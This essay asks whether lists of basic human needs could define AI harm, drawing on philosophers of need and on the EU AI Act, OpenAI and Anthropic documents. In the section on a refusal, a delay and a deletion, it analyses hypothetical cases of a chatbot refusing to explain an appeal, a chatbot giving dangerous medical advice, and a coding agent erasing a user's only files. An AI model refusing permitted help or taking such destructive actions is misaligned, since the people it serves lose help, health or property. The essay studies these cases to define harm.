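# Can a list of basic human needs serve as a standard of AI harm?

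## Needs, harm and what a harm standard must decide

A basic need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, regardless of what they want. Food and shelter are on nearly every list. Development economists began drawing up such lists in the 1970s to decide what aid should achieve, and economists and philosophers have since added thresholds, the levels below which a need counts as unmet. AI developers and regulators now have to decide when an AI system has harmed someone, and how badly. A harm standard is a rule for deciding this, and a list of basic needs could serve as one.

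Take a mother and two children who live partly on a monthly food benefit. The agency that pays it runs software that compares recipients' records with wage data. The software matches the mother to a stranger with the same name and a full-time job, marks the household as over the income limit, and stops the payment. She finds out at a supermarket till, and the agency takes seven weeks to correct the mistake. (The family is invented, though public agencies in several countries have made errors much like this one with real systems.)

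Almost everyone would call this a harm, but it is harder to say why. An answer based on need would be that three people went without enough to eat. The family also lost money and the agency broke its own rules, but neither fact is enough to explain the harm, since anyone who pays a parking fine loses money and the agency would also break its rules by sending a letter to the wrong address.

To produce a verdict on the case, a harm standard must specify which losses count, how large they must be, what baseline to compare them with, when to attribute a loss to a system, and who decides.

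The mother lost a month or two of payments, missed many meals, spent several afternoons on hold and probably lost some trust in the agency. Under a standard based on needs, the missed meals count as harm, and the lost money counts mainly because it would have bought meals. Everything she minded, including the afternoons on hold, would count under a standard based on preferences.

*Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an encyclopedia entry, measures the size of an unmet need as the gap between what a person has and what she would require to meet the need in full. In its example, a woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500 has a claim to 500 more. If the mother were in that position for seven weeks, she would miss 24,500 kilocalories, about twelve days' food. If the agency had fixed the error overnight, she would have missed 500, which few people would call serious. The standard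 needs a threshold somewhere between these two cases, and it has to account for how long the gap lasts as well as how large it is.

The baseline is the situation with which one compares the family's actual situation. It could be the family's situation the month before, what would have happened without the software, or what the law entitled the family to. All three give the same answer in the case as told, but they can give different answers if the facts change a little. If the software wrongly refuses a first-time applicant, she has as much food as she had last month but less than she was entitled to. If the clerks whom the software replaced used to make the same mistake twice as often, recipients as a group do better with the software, but a clerk might have decided this particular mother's case correctly.

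Attribution is less clear. A data broker supplied the wage file, a vendor wrote the matching rule, a caseworker approved four hundred closures with one click, and the agency had cut its appeals staff the year before. If any one of these had not happened, the family might have eaten normally. Whether "the AI system" harmed them depends on how much of that chain counts as the system, and on whether the harm can still be attributed to the system when a caseworker approved the closures.

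Finally, somebody has to answer all these questions, whether a legislature, a company, a court, the model itself or the family. The choice matters because they may disagree. The mother, for example, might say that she could bear the hunger but cannot forgive the letter accusing her of fraud.

### Needs, wants and satisfiers

People often want things they do not need, and sometimes do not want things they need, as when a small child refuses vegetables. The distinction matters morally because a need seems to give other people a strong reason to act, and a want only a weak one.

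In 1965 the political theorist Brian Barry doubted that calling something a need adds any justification of its own. On Barry's account, every claim of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", so its moral importance depends entirely on Y. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, for example, but that is no reason to provide one. The philosopher David Wiggins replied that some needs don't depend on a particular project, because saying that people need food already means that they will come to harm without it. Wiggins called these needs categorical, and they are the kind that belongs on a list of basic needs. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* adds a refinement from Garrett Thomson that is useful for a harm standard, which is that a need gives others a reason to act only when it is currently unmet. Everyone needs sleep, but nobody has a reason to offer a bed to someone who has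 just slept well.

Needs and wants also overlap, since a person can need something because they desire it. Harry Frankfurt (1984) distinguished desires that a person could give up from desires that they cannot, such as an addiction. In Frankfurt's sense of harm, someone who goes without a thing they could stop wanting is not harmed, but an addict who goes without the drug is. A sick person without medicine is also harmed, because they need it whether or not they desire it.

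The distinction matters most in practice where many small wants compete with a few large needs. Reader recounts in *A Philosophy of Need* that Wiggins came to the subject through proposals for new ring roads in London. Supporters of the roads added up the time that a vast number of drivers would save, and the total far outweighed the loss of the homes and communities in the way. A company that sells benefits software could make the same calculation. If a million recipients each wait ten minutes less, the software has saved nineteen years of human time, and a few hundred hungry families may barely affect the total. Someone who thinks this calculation leaves out something important already has some sympathy with a needs standard.

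Lists of needs get into difficulty once they become specific. A Bedouin may claim to need camels and a New Yorker a working subway. Refrigerators, central heating and the internet all passed from luxury to necessity in living memory, which feeds the suspicion that a need is just a want that society has come to expect people to satisfy. The usual reply is to separate needs from their satisfiers. A satisfier is a good, service, activity or relationship that meets a need in a particular place. People everywhere need protection from hazards in their environment, but sensible precautions for an Inuit family differ from those for a family in a region where mosquitoes carry disease. The need stays put while the satisfiers vary. (Len Doyal and Ian Gough, whose theory of need dates from 1991, add a middle layer of "intermediate needs", such as protective housing, which support health or autonomy in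 every culture.)

The software took away a food benefit, which is a satisfier, and this may or may not have left a need unmet. A family can lose every payment without going hungry if a grandmother next door cooks for the children for seven weeks, though she may then run short herself. If one of the children has diabetes, the same lost payments do more damage, because people differ in how well they can turn food or medicine into health. An agency can count stopped payments from its own database, but counting unmet needs costs far more because the agency has to find out who ate what.

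The economist Amartya Sen developed different terms for the same subject. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. If a mother skips dinner because her benefit card is empty and her neighbour skips it for a religious fast, both lack the same functioning that evening, but only the neighbour has the capability to eat.

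### How basic needs entered policy and lost their place

In 1976 the World Employment Conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, proposed that governments make meeting basic needs the overriding aim of development policy. Governments would put every household's food, water, shelter and clothing first, even if this slowed economic growth. Governments, unions and employers' organisations endorsed the idea. Reader credits the groundwork to Dharam Ghai and colleagues at the ILO, and then to a group working for the World Bank. That group included Paul Streeten, Frances Stewart and Mahbub ul Haq, and produced the book *First Things First*.

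The basic needs approach dominated thinking about global poverty into the early 1980s, but by the end of the decade policy-makers had largely moved to capabilities. Sen argued in 1984 that the basic needs approach was too narrow and focused too much on commodities, such as grain, rather than on what they do for the people who use them. He also feared that concentrating on minimum requirements might weaken opposition to inequality in general. Later advocates of the capabilities approach, including Sabina Alkire, stressed that it puts choice and participation at the centre.

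The complaint about commodities does not fit its targets very well, since Streeten and Stewart both counted employment among the needs, though it may fit what agencies did in the field. The point about inequality is sound for development policy, where it is a real limitation that a list of needs defines what is enough but not who should get the surplus above that level. In a harm standard, this looks more like an advantage, because the standard has to separate grave losses from the many minor ones.

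Using capabilities also brings back the problem of choosing a list. The option to buy a fancy sports car is a capability, but nobody owes it to anyone. Sen therefore singled out "basic capabilities", and Martha Nussbaum named ten that a dignified life requires. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* treats this as the same exercise as identifying universal human needs, which seems right, since both require saying what people cannot do without. Ul Haq, from the World Bank group, launched the UN's Human Development Report in 1990 with an index inspired by Sen. A later, related index, the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), counts overlapping deprivations in health, education and living standards, which to an outsider looks much like a list of needs.

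### How law and developers define AI harm now

The European Union's AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, works with the term "serious incident". The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
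- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act settles which losses count by giving a closed list. It also treats attribution broadly, since "indirectly" probably means that a loss can still be attributed to the software when a caseworker's click came in between. The definition includes the word "serious" but gives no scale for size, and it omits the word for fundamental rights. It sets no general baseline, although for rights the legal baseline is what the person was entitled to. The Act also settles who decides by having providers of high-risk systems report and national authorities follow up.

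If the family lived in the EU, hunger itself would not be on the list. Someone would have to show that seven weeks of too little food seriously harmed a person's health. It might be easier to show a breach of fundamental rights, if the false match also breached a duty to keep personal data accurate or not to discriminate. The family's case would then depend on the data error, and the missing meals would not be part of it.

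OpenAI takes another approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is to minimise harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This describes careful conduct, and foreseeability helps decide which consequences to attribute to a model, but it leaves open which consequences are harms and how bad they have to be. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), aimed to protect the company from legal and reputational harm and to prevent "serious harm to users or others", relying on the word "serious" to set the threshold.

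Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the red lines were unchanged but the list of risk sources was different. OpenAI used to sort risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. It now sorts them into manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The new list is a scheme for attribution because it classifies a harm by where it started. Mowshowitz objects that it merges misaligned goals with execution errors. This is a good objection for deciding how to prevent the next failure, but it makes no difference to the family whether the software had the wrong goal or made an error in the match.

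OpenAI is clearest on who decides. The company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications inside them, and users direct the model's work inside both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". But the mother in the food case is neither user nor developer. The agency is the customer, and she is a third party who cannot instruct the model. Her protection comes from the firm limits, the duty to weigh foreseeable consequences, and care, one of the five values, which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of those affected.

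Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models, is much more explicit about losses. It covers physical, psychological, financial, societal "or other" harms, and they may fall on users, on the businesses that deploy the model, on third parties, on non-human beings or on the world. Harms to Anthropic's own reputation and finances make up a separate class. Hardly any loss falls outside this. In place of a threshold Anthropic gives a set of considerations that raise or lower the weight of a harm:

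- how probable it is
- how severe and how reversible
- how many people it affects
- what difference the model's action makes, for instance when the information is freely available anyway
- whether the model is the proximate cause
- how far the model is responsible, for instance if someone deceived it
- whether the person at risk consented
- how vulnerable the people involved are

The item about what difference the action makes compares the outcome with a baseline of what would have happened without the model. Several other items deal with attribution, where Anthropic goes further than the EU or OpenAI. It holds the model to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what someone instructed it to do, and treats direct harm as generally worse than harm through another person's free choice. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to a future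 burglar, though both may have done wrong. Anthropic also counts the downsides of refusing to help, such as failing to support people seeking access to important resources. Turning the mother away when she asked how to appeal would therefore count against a chatbot.

Anthropic leaves most decisions about harm to the model's judgment, within a few hard constraints and under the company's guidance. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but wrote it for its general-access models and says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

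These texts are weakest in defining how large a harm is. The EU's legislators and both companies use words like "serious" and "severity" without tying them to any condition of the person harmed. Anthropic's method also lets enough benefit outweigh almost any harm short of the hard constraints, much as drivers' saved time outweighed people's homes in the case for the ring roads. A list of needs with thresholds would identify a small number of losses and the point at which each becomes grave. It would not show how to attribute a harm, so it could replace at most part of these texts.

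### Three users of a standard

Different parties would have to apply a harm standard, with very different information.

A model responding to a request has access to one conversation and usually cannot check who the user is. Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot for a script that closes every food-payment account on a list of wage matches. The conversation doesn't show how many matches are false or how much food each household has, so the model can only estimate the probability that someone will fall below a threshold. A list of needs could still help it identify food payments as an area where errors do grave damage, and suggest that the script send a notice and wait for a reply before closing any account.

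A developer deciding whether to release a product has to consider its effects on a whole population. Suppose the matching software will handle a million households a year and wrongly cut off 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000, where clerks used to wrongly cut off one percent, or 10,000. The release spares 5,000 households compared with the clerks, but harms 5,000 compared with what the law entitles them to. Both figures are correct, so the developer has to know which comparison the standard uses before using the error rate to judge the release. Unlike the model in mid-conversation, the developer can also run tests first and redesign the product, for instance so that payments continue until a person has confirmed the match.

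A regulator classifies an incident after it has happened to particular people, when probabilities no longer matter much. The regulator needs a rule that two officials would apply in the same way and that will survive a challenge from the company's lawyers. Much of the work is attributing the harm, because the vendor will blame the caseworker and the agency will blame the vendor. Thresholds are also easiest to use at this stage, because an inspector can ask the mother how many meals the family missed and for how many weeks, then compare her answer with a written minimum.

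## Whether harm can be defined by unmet need

An inspector who compares the mother's missed meals with a written minimum assumes that falling below the minimum is a harm. The obvious reason is that people need food. But philosophers usually define needing something as being harmed without it, so this explanation is circular.

Defining harm as unmet need is circular if need is itself defined by harm, as it is in David Wiggins's account. *Absolute Biological Needs* (McLeod, 2014) quotes him as holding that a person needs a thing absolutely if and only if, things being as they are, they can avoid harm only by having it. If harm then means going without what one needs, people come to harm when they lack something without which they come to harm. This is true, but it rules nothing out. The mother's lawyer can say that she needed not to spend her afternoons on hold because the wait harmed her,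 and the agency's lawyer can deny both the need and the harm, without either giving the other a reason.

Defining harm as unmet need is circular if a need is defined as something a person is harmed by lacking. This doesn't affect an official who works from a finished list, because they only have to check for the items it names, such as food and shelter. But whoever writes the list has to justify including food and leaving out sports cars. To do that without circularity, they must explain either need or harm without relying on the other.

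### Barry's argument and the replies

Brian Barry held that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". This view would avoid the circle of defining harm by need and need by harm, because Y can be any purpose and doesn't have to mention harm. Barry's evidence was that whenever someone claims to need a thing, it makes sense to ask what for. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that Barry conceded that in some "core" cases nobody has to ask, because the context shows that the purpose is something like health. Even there, Barry thought, the interesting questions are all about purposes. If so, a needs standard adds little. If children need food in order to stay healthy, a regulator could write a standard about health without mentioning needs.

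Wiggins replied with the example of a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. One can agree that the suit costs £200 and still tell him that he doesn't need the money, because he doesn't need the suit. If Barry were right, the man could win the argument by naming any purpose for the suit, such as a wedding. Wiggins thinks that isn't enough, and that the man has to show that his life will be blighted without the suit. So "need" has a second, categorical sense, in which needing something already implies being harmed without it.

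Garrett Thomson gave all statements of need the form "X is a necessary condition of A's f-ing in circumstances C". The need is instrumental if "f-ing" stands for one of A's goals, and fundamental if it stands for not suffering serious harm.

Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, takes Barry's side. When someone is said to need food and no purpose is given, listeners assume one that would fit anybody, such as staying alive or avoiding harm, and "need" doesn't require a second sense to explain this. Brandon's worry about Wiggins is mostly practical. When the purpose is unstated, an ungenerous official can reduce it to bare survival by asking "do you really need that?" Stating the purpose is therefore useful in a harm standard, whoever is right about the word. A rule that says families need food "to stay healthy and to work and study normally" protects them better than one that says only that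 they need food.

McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, accepts that an absolute need can always be a need *for* something, but argues that the something can be an outcome rather than a purpose. A plant needs water whether or not anybody wants the plant to live. This seems right, and it means Barry could be correct about the form of the sentence without needs depending on anyone's aims.

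Defining harm by unmet need is still circular, however, because Wiggins and Thomson both define need in terms of harm. Fletcher argues in *Needing and Necessity* that this makes talk of needs dispensable, a conclusion they would rather avoid. "Need" works like "must" on this account, so "Hillary needs water" means that Hillary has water in every possible situation in which she avoids harm. Anyone who understands harm can then say everything that talk of needs says, or as Fletcher puts it, "We don't need needs-talk." Appealing to *serious* harm doesn't help a theorist who wants needs to be the foundation of morality, because that theorist still has to say what makes a harm serious without appealing to what people have moral reason to prevent. If Fletcher is right, a list of needs may be a good indicator of harm, but it can't define harm.

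### Starting from harm

Frankfurt distinguishes volitional needs, which depend on a desire, from non-volitional needs, such as a diabetic's need for insulin. A volitional need is free if the person can give up the desire and constrained if they can't. Someone with a constrained need comes to harm by going without, so a standard that followed Frankfurt exactly would count it as a harm when a bank's software blocks a compulsive gambler's bets. That is hard to accept as the final judgment on the case.

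According to Colton's *To Have a Need* (2023), Frankfurt also said a little about harm, tying it to becoming worse off than one was, with the badness adding up over time. A patient in stable but constant pain therefore suffers more harm with each day without a cure.

Wiggins offered tests for picking out the needs that matter morally. Badness is how grave the harm would be if the need went unmet, and urgency is how pressing it is to prevent that harm. A need is entrenched if nothing can change it, and substitutable if something else would do. Wiggins calls a need vital when it is bad to leave unmet, entrenched and hardly substitutable. The mother's need for food is vital, but her need for this particular payment may not be if the grandmother next door can cook. Separating badness from urgency also helps a regulator, because a pension error that will leave someone destitute in ten years may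 be as bad as a lost ambulance call but can wait for an audit. However, because badness is itself a measure of harm, the tests can rank harms but can't define them.

Colton's more exact analysis begins from faults in Wiggins's formula. If you woke up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt, you would need warm clothes. You would also need a campfire, and if someone offered you a dune buggy, you would say you needed that too. But any one of the three would be enough for you to survive unharmed, so Wiggins's formula counts none of them as a need, only something as general as "whatever will keep you warm or get you out". The formula also implies that you need to skip tomorrow's painful dental appointment, because there is no other way to get through tomorrow unharmed.

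Colton instead compares how life would go with the thing and without it. A person now needs something if and only if both of these hold:

- Without it, some stretch of the person's life from now on would be unsatisfactory, and worse than with it.
- Without it, the person's life from now on would be worse in total.

"Unsatisfactory" means below a threshold of life quality. Suppose the threshold is 50 on some scale, and the mother's family would spend the seven weeks at 45 with the food benefit and at 30 without it. They need the benefit, even though it doesn't lift them to 50. A family that would drop from 80 to 60 doesn't need it. The second condition accounts for the dentist, since one bad day prevents months of toothache. It also accounts for an airline passenger who accepts cash to take a later flight, and so didn't need to keep the original seat.

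On this analysis, an unmet need is harmful because the person's life goes badly for a while, worse than it would have gone otherwise, and nothing makes up for it. This explanation avoids the circularity because it doesn't mention need. But it requires somebody to set a threshold, and it depends on a judgment about the quality of a whole life, which no benefits inspector can make.

Colton sets the threshold at what people ordinarily call a good life, far above any list of basic needs, though the analysis also works with a lower one. Fletcher's example of Flourishing Felipe shows the problem with a low threshold. Felipe's life is going very well until he contracts an illness that will bring long periods of moderate pain and far less enjoyment, but won't kill him or take away his ability to act. Without a transplant he would still be above any minimal threshold, yet he plainly seems to need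 one. A high threshold includes Felipe but weakens the priority of needs. Colton imagines a god who can turn one person's good year into a blissful one by letting a stranger's migraine last five minutes longer, and thinks the god perhaps ought to do it. A planner could defend the London ring roads with much the same reasoning.

A second version of the analysis deals with risk. You need to keep away from a bomb that has a 70 percent chance of going off, even though you might walk past it unharmed. Colton therefore uses expected quality, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances. This suits a developer, who knows a product's error rate but not whom the errors will harm. But averaging makes the need for a safeguard depend on how well a person's life is already going. Suppose the matching software has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly cutting off any given household, which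 would then spend some weeks at 30. For a household that would otherwise be at 45, the risk lowers expected quality to 44.925, further below the threshold, so the household needs a safeguard, such as advance notice. For a household at 60, expected quality falls to 59.85, which is still satisfactory, so the formula implies that this household doesn't need a safeguard against the same hunger. By the same reasoning, people whose lives are going well would seem not to need seat belts, which Colton means to include.

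### Starting from need

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, instead explain harm in terms of need. They discuss John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. If offending someone counted as harming them, the principle would give the state a reason to restrict almost any speech. McLeod and colleagues therefore want an account of harm that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about what happened.

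They begin with living things in general. A need is absolute if the being that has it can't give it up. A hunger striker can refuse food, for example, but can't stop needing it. McLeod and colleagues argue that one can know what an organism needs to survive without first deciding what is good or bad for it, much as a gardener can know how much light a fern requires without any theory of what makes a fern's life go well. Harm comes in afterwards. One party's conduct harms another being if and only if it does at least one of these things:

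1. It causes or prolongs damage within that being which removes, suspends or reduces a need-meeting power, or stops one from developing.
2. It causes or prolongs conditions around that being which get in the way of developing its need-meeting powers or using them fully. For anyone who is or could become a person, it is also enough if the conditions get in the way of a full and informed use of the moral powers.

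A need-meeting power is an ability by which a being gets what it needs, such as a predator's ability to hunt. A jaguar in a zoo is typically harmed under the second clause, even if its keepers feed it well. In people, these powers presumably include digesting food, walking to a shop, and earning or claiming the money to pay. The moral powers, a concept from the philosopher John Rawls, are the abilities to judge what is just and unjust and to form a conception of the good, which is roughly a view of what makes life worth living.

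When the software stops the mother's payment, her empty card makes it harder to feed herself and her children, so the second clause applies even though her body has not yet changed. If weeks of hunger then weaken them, the first clause applies too. The letter accusing her of fraud is not in itself a harm, however much she minds it, because disrespect does not reduce any of these powers. If the letter frightened her out of applying again, that effect would be a harm.

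This avoids circularity for food and water, because people need them to survive and survival is not defined by harm. Needs beyond survival are harder to justify. Someone who puts schooling on a list has to say what people need it for, and answering "to avoid harm" would make the definition circular again. They could instead appeal to the moral powers and say that people need schooling because without it they could not judge and choose as citizens. A list-writer could justify many entries this way, but would have to rely on Rawls's idea of a citizen, which not everyone shares. McLeod and colleagues also acknowledge that a full defence would have to address Fletcher's arguments, and they don't attempt one.

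A more practical weakness is that the definition has no threshold for severity. A supermarket that closes early interferes with someone's full use of their power to meet a need, so the definition counts it as harm, even though it is too minor to report as an incident.

### Worse off than what?

The main rival accounts define harm by comparison. On a temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On a counterfactual account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Researchers have turned a version of the counterfactual account into a formal measure for algorithms. The food case involved both baselines. McLeod and colleagues claim that their definition handles three kinds of case that are difficult for one or the other account.

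Suppose someone blocks the road while an ambulance is on its way to an injured cyclist. The cyclist is no worse off just after the road closes than just before, so blocking it is not a harm on the temporal account, though it is on the counterfactual account. McLeod and colleagues also count it as a harm, because blocking the road prolonged a condition that was destroying the cyclist's powers.

The counterfactual account does worse with failures to benefit. If a stranger could have paid the mother's grocery bill and didn't, she is worse off than if the stranger had paid, so the account implies that the stranger harmed her. On the needs-based definition, merely leaving someone's need unmet is not harm, because it does not prevent, reduce or obstruct anything.

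A simple counterfactual account also has a problem when someone else would have done the same damage. Suppose a clerk would have made the same false match on the same morning. The family would have gone hungry either way, so on this account the software did them no harm. McLeod and colleagues would say that it did, because its error emptied the card. Vendors often point out that human staff make mistakes too. That is relevant to whether an agency should buy the software, but it seems a poor reason to tell this family that the software did not harm them.

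The definition seems to be comparative, although McLeod and colleagues call it non-comparative because it contains no explicit comparison with another time or another course of events. Prolonging an emergency means making it last longer than it otherwise would have, and reducing a power means leaving less of it than there was before. Suppose a second person would have blocked the ambulance one street later. If "prolong" has its ordinary counterfactual meaning, the first person prolonged nothing, and the problem of the clerk arises again. The definition avoids this problem only if it means that the first person's roadblock actually caused the delay, whatever else would have happened. This reading is reasonable, but applying the definition then depends largely on a theory of causation that it doesn't include.

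McLeod and colleagues also discuss an example from the philosopher Folland, in which an organisation attacks a city's water supply and people in a prosperous district end up in slightly poorer health, though none of them is badly off. This would not be a harm on a common non-comparative account, which defines harming as putting someone into a bad state, or on a needs standard that counted only people below a threshold. McLeod and colleagues do count it as a harm, because anything detrimental to health is detrimental to need-meeting powers. Their definition therefore supports only part of a needs standard with thresholds. The sensible way to combine the two is to use the definition to decide whether there was a harm and the threshold to decide whether it was grave. Felipe's illness and the contaminated water would then count as harms, and the family's hunger as a grave one.

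### A refusal, a delay and a deletion

Read strictly, the definition might never apply to an AI system, because it refers to harm by an agent. McLeod and colleagues describe moral agents as beings with needs of their own who can reason about what to do and deserve praise or blame, and they hold that inanimate things have no needs. On this reading, the harm in the food case would come from the conduct of the agency or the vendor. But they also write of events that harm an organism, and this looser usage is enough for asking whether harm occurred before asking who is responsible for it.

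Suppose the mother asks a chatbot how to appeal and it declines to discuss legal matters. On a simple counterfactual account, the refusal harms her if an answer would have got the payments back sooner. On the needs-based definition it does not, since she is as able to appeal as she was before she asked. The needs-based definition does find harm if the chatbot tells her, falsely, that no appeal exists, because that interferes with a power she had. It also counts the refusal as a harm if the agency has closed its offices and phone lines and made the chatbot the only route to an appeal, because the agency has then created conditions that stop her from claiming food money, and the refusal puts them into effect. Some refusals are therefore harmful, but counting every unhelpful refusal as a harm would make chatbots responsible for many unmet needs they did nothing to create.

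Delayed emergency care resembles the case of the blocked road. Suppose a man with chest pain is about to leave for hospital when a chatbot tells him that it is probably indigestion and can wait until morning. The advice keeps him at home and prolongs a condition that is damaging his heart, so it harms him under the needs-based definition. Now suppose that dispatch software diverts an ambulance from him to a child who has stopped breathing. That also prolongs his emergency, so it counts as a harm, though probably a justified one. McLeod and colleagues treat harm as only one reason among others, and a weightier reason can outweigh it. An incident database built on their definition would have to record the diversion without implying that the software made a mistake.

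The hardest case is a coding agent that is asked to free up space on a laptop and erases the only copies of the user's files. If the files were invoices and bookings she needs to earn her living, losing them interferes with her power to meet her needs and counts as a harm. If they were ten years of family photographs, the loss probably doesn't count. McLeod and colleagues class vandalism as a way of wronging people without harming them. They reject Mill's claim that preventing harm is the only ground for coercion, so on their view a state can still punish vandals for violating people's rights.

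If a company or regulator has "harm" as its only category and defines it by unmet need, the loss of someone's photographs will go unrecorded. Adding photographs to the list of needs would weaken it, because with enough ingenuity one can argue that people need any possession, and the list would then no longer separate grave losses from the rest. It would be better to keep the list narrow and record losses of property under a separate heading, as the EU's AI Act already does when it covers serious harm to property alongside death and injury.

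Even so, this narrow meaning of "harm" would sound wrong to many of the people it applied to. Suppose the lost file was a novelist's only manuscript. She can still judge what is just, form a view of a good life and buy groceries, so on the needs-based definition the coding agent has wronged her without harming her. On Colton's analysis, she needed the file if the next year goes badly without it and nothing later makes up for that. Frankfurt would agree that she needed it if she could not stop wanting the book. Most people would say that the deletion harmed her, and a standard meant for public use should allow them to say so. A list of basic needs would then define only the grave harms, and the standard would need another basis for counting the loss of the manuscript as harm.

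## How theories of need choose the list and set the thresholds

If a list of needs is to define the grave harms, someone has to justify what is on it. A committee that asked its members what they couldn't do without might get answers particular to each person, such as a novelist's manuscripts or a gambler's betting account. Len Doyal and Ian Gough instead derived their list from what people need in order to live among others. David Braybrooke started from the roles adults fill in a society, David Miller from the idea of a decent life, and Martha Nussbaum from human dignity. The four lists overlap a good deal, but they differ on several matters that AI systems are likely to affect, including work and surveillance.

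### From participation to eleven needs

Doyal and Gough begin with serious harm. Gough's *Lists and thresholds* defines it as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good". Feeling anxious or unhappy is not enough. He also describes it as an impediment to taking part in society, because people everywhere live in social groups and learn what they are capable of by dealing with others in them. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone's most basic interest is to participate in some form of life without serious arbitrary limits.

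This avoids defining need and harm in terms of each other, since one can describe participation without mentioning either. But Gough's two descriptions of serious harm don't always cover the same cases. The novelist who lost her only manuscript can still work, vote and see her friends, so she participates as fully as before. If she lived for that book, one could argue that the loss disabled her pursuit of the good. Doyal and Gough build the rest of their theory on participation, so it doesn't count her loss as serious harm.

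Doyal and Gough then draw on Kant to argue that people need a working body and a mind that can deliberate and choose if they are to act at all and be responsible for what they do. They conclude that physical health and autonomy are the two basic needs in any culture. Autonomy here is the fairly modest ability to form aims, work out how to achieve them and notice when the plan is failing. It depends on a person's mental health, on how well they understand their own culture (for which they need teachers), and on their opportunities to do things that matter in that culture. Doyal and Gough look for breakdowns of autonomy rather than degrees of excellence. For example, depressed people in very different cultures report hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy, even where they explain the condition in incompatible ways.

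Critical autonomy, a higher level, is the capacity to compare the rules of one's culture with those of others, work to change them and, if necessary, leave. It requires political freedom.

Health and autonomy are too abstract for an inspector to check, and satisfiers such as rice and bread are too local to put on a universal list. Doyal and Gough bridge the gap with "universal satisfier characteristics", the properties of goods, services, activities and relationships that improve health or autonomy in every culture. Rice and bread both supply calories, and a tent and a flat can both keep out the rain. Doyal and Gough group these properties into eleven intermediate needs, of which roughly the first six support health and the last five autonomy:

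1. nutritious food and clean water
2. protective housing
3. a non-hazardous work environment
4. a non-hazardous physical environment
5. safe birth control and child-bearing
6. appropriate health care
7. a secure childhood
8. significant primary relationships
9. physical security
10. economic security
11. appropriate education

This theory counts something as a need only if it contributes to health and autonomy universally. Sexual relationships therefore don't count. Most adults want them and many are healthier for having them, but some people live healthy and autonomous lives without sex. If a dating app's software bans a man by mistake, he loses nothing on the list unless the ban also deprives him of close relationships in general.

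Gough states the test in two ways, however. In one version, a thing must contribute to health and autonomy everywhere, and in the other it must be necessary for them. Only the second, stricter version clearly excludes sex, and a harm standard should probably use it, because many pleasant things contribute to health without being necessary for it. But the strict version could also exclude some of the eleven needs. Plenty of people stay healthy and autonomous without a job, so they don't need a safe workplace. The sensible reading is that anyone who works needs a workplace that won't injure them.

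Doyal and Gough fill in the list using medical and social science, anthropology and people's own experience, and they expect it to change as knowledge grows. They admit that their grouping of needs is partly arbitrary. This affects any standard that counts unmet needs, because a flooded family has one unmet need if housing is a single item and two if shelter and sanitation are listed separately.

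### How much is enough

Doyal and Gough set the threshold for intermediate needs at the "minimum optimorum", or minopt, which is the smallest amount that produces the optimum level of health or autonomy. A hungry person gains a lot from another meal, someone who has nearly enough gains a little, and eventually another meal adds nothing. A woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day is below the minopt at 1,500, and eating 3,000 instead of 2,000 would not improve her health.

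Food suits this approach because, past a certain amount, more food brings no further benefit. Gough calls the general relationship between the amount people have and the benefit they get asymptotic, but a strictly asymptotic curve never becomes flat. Suppose a village without clean water has 80 stomach infections a year per hundred people, and each extra ten litres of clean water per person per day halves that number. Thirty litres bring it down to 10 and fifty litres to 2.5, but no amount brings it to zero. Somebody has to decide what infection rate is low enough, and the minopt depends on that decision.

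Braybrooke wanted social policy to meet the most important needs first. *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements*, by MacIntosh, describes a problem that health care poses for this view. Everyone needs to stay alive, and doctors can prolong more and more lives at great expense, so this one need could use up the resources for all the others. MacIntosh suggests that people's legitimate needs limit one another, and that communities should approve only projects that they can carry out together with finite resources. A harm standard can avoid much of the difficulty because it only requires judging whether a system took away care that someone would or should have had, not how much care society owes everyone. But the difficulty returns if the system rations a treatment such as dialysis.

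Doyal and Gough set the standard for health and autonomy themselves at an optimum rather than a bare minimum, and they define two levels of it. At the participation optimum, people have the health, abilities and means to choose which of their culture's activities to take part in. At the critical optimum, they can also question that culture, try to change it through politics or join another. To set a numerical standard, Doyal and Gough use the best results any country has achieved, which in the late 1980s were Sweden's. For poorer countries they use a "constrained optimum", the best results among countries at a similar level of development. Costa Rica set it for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones.

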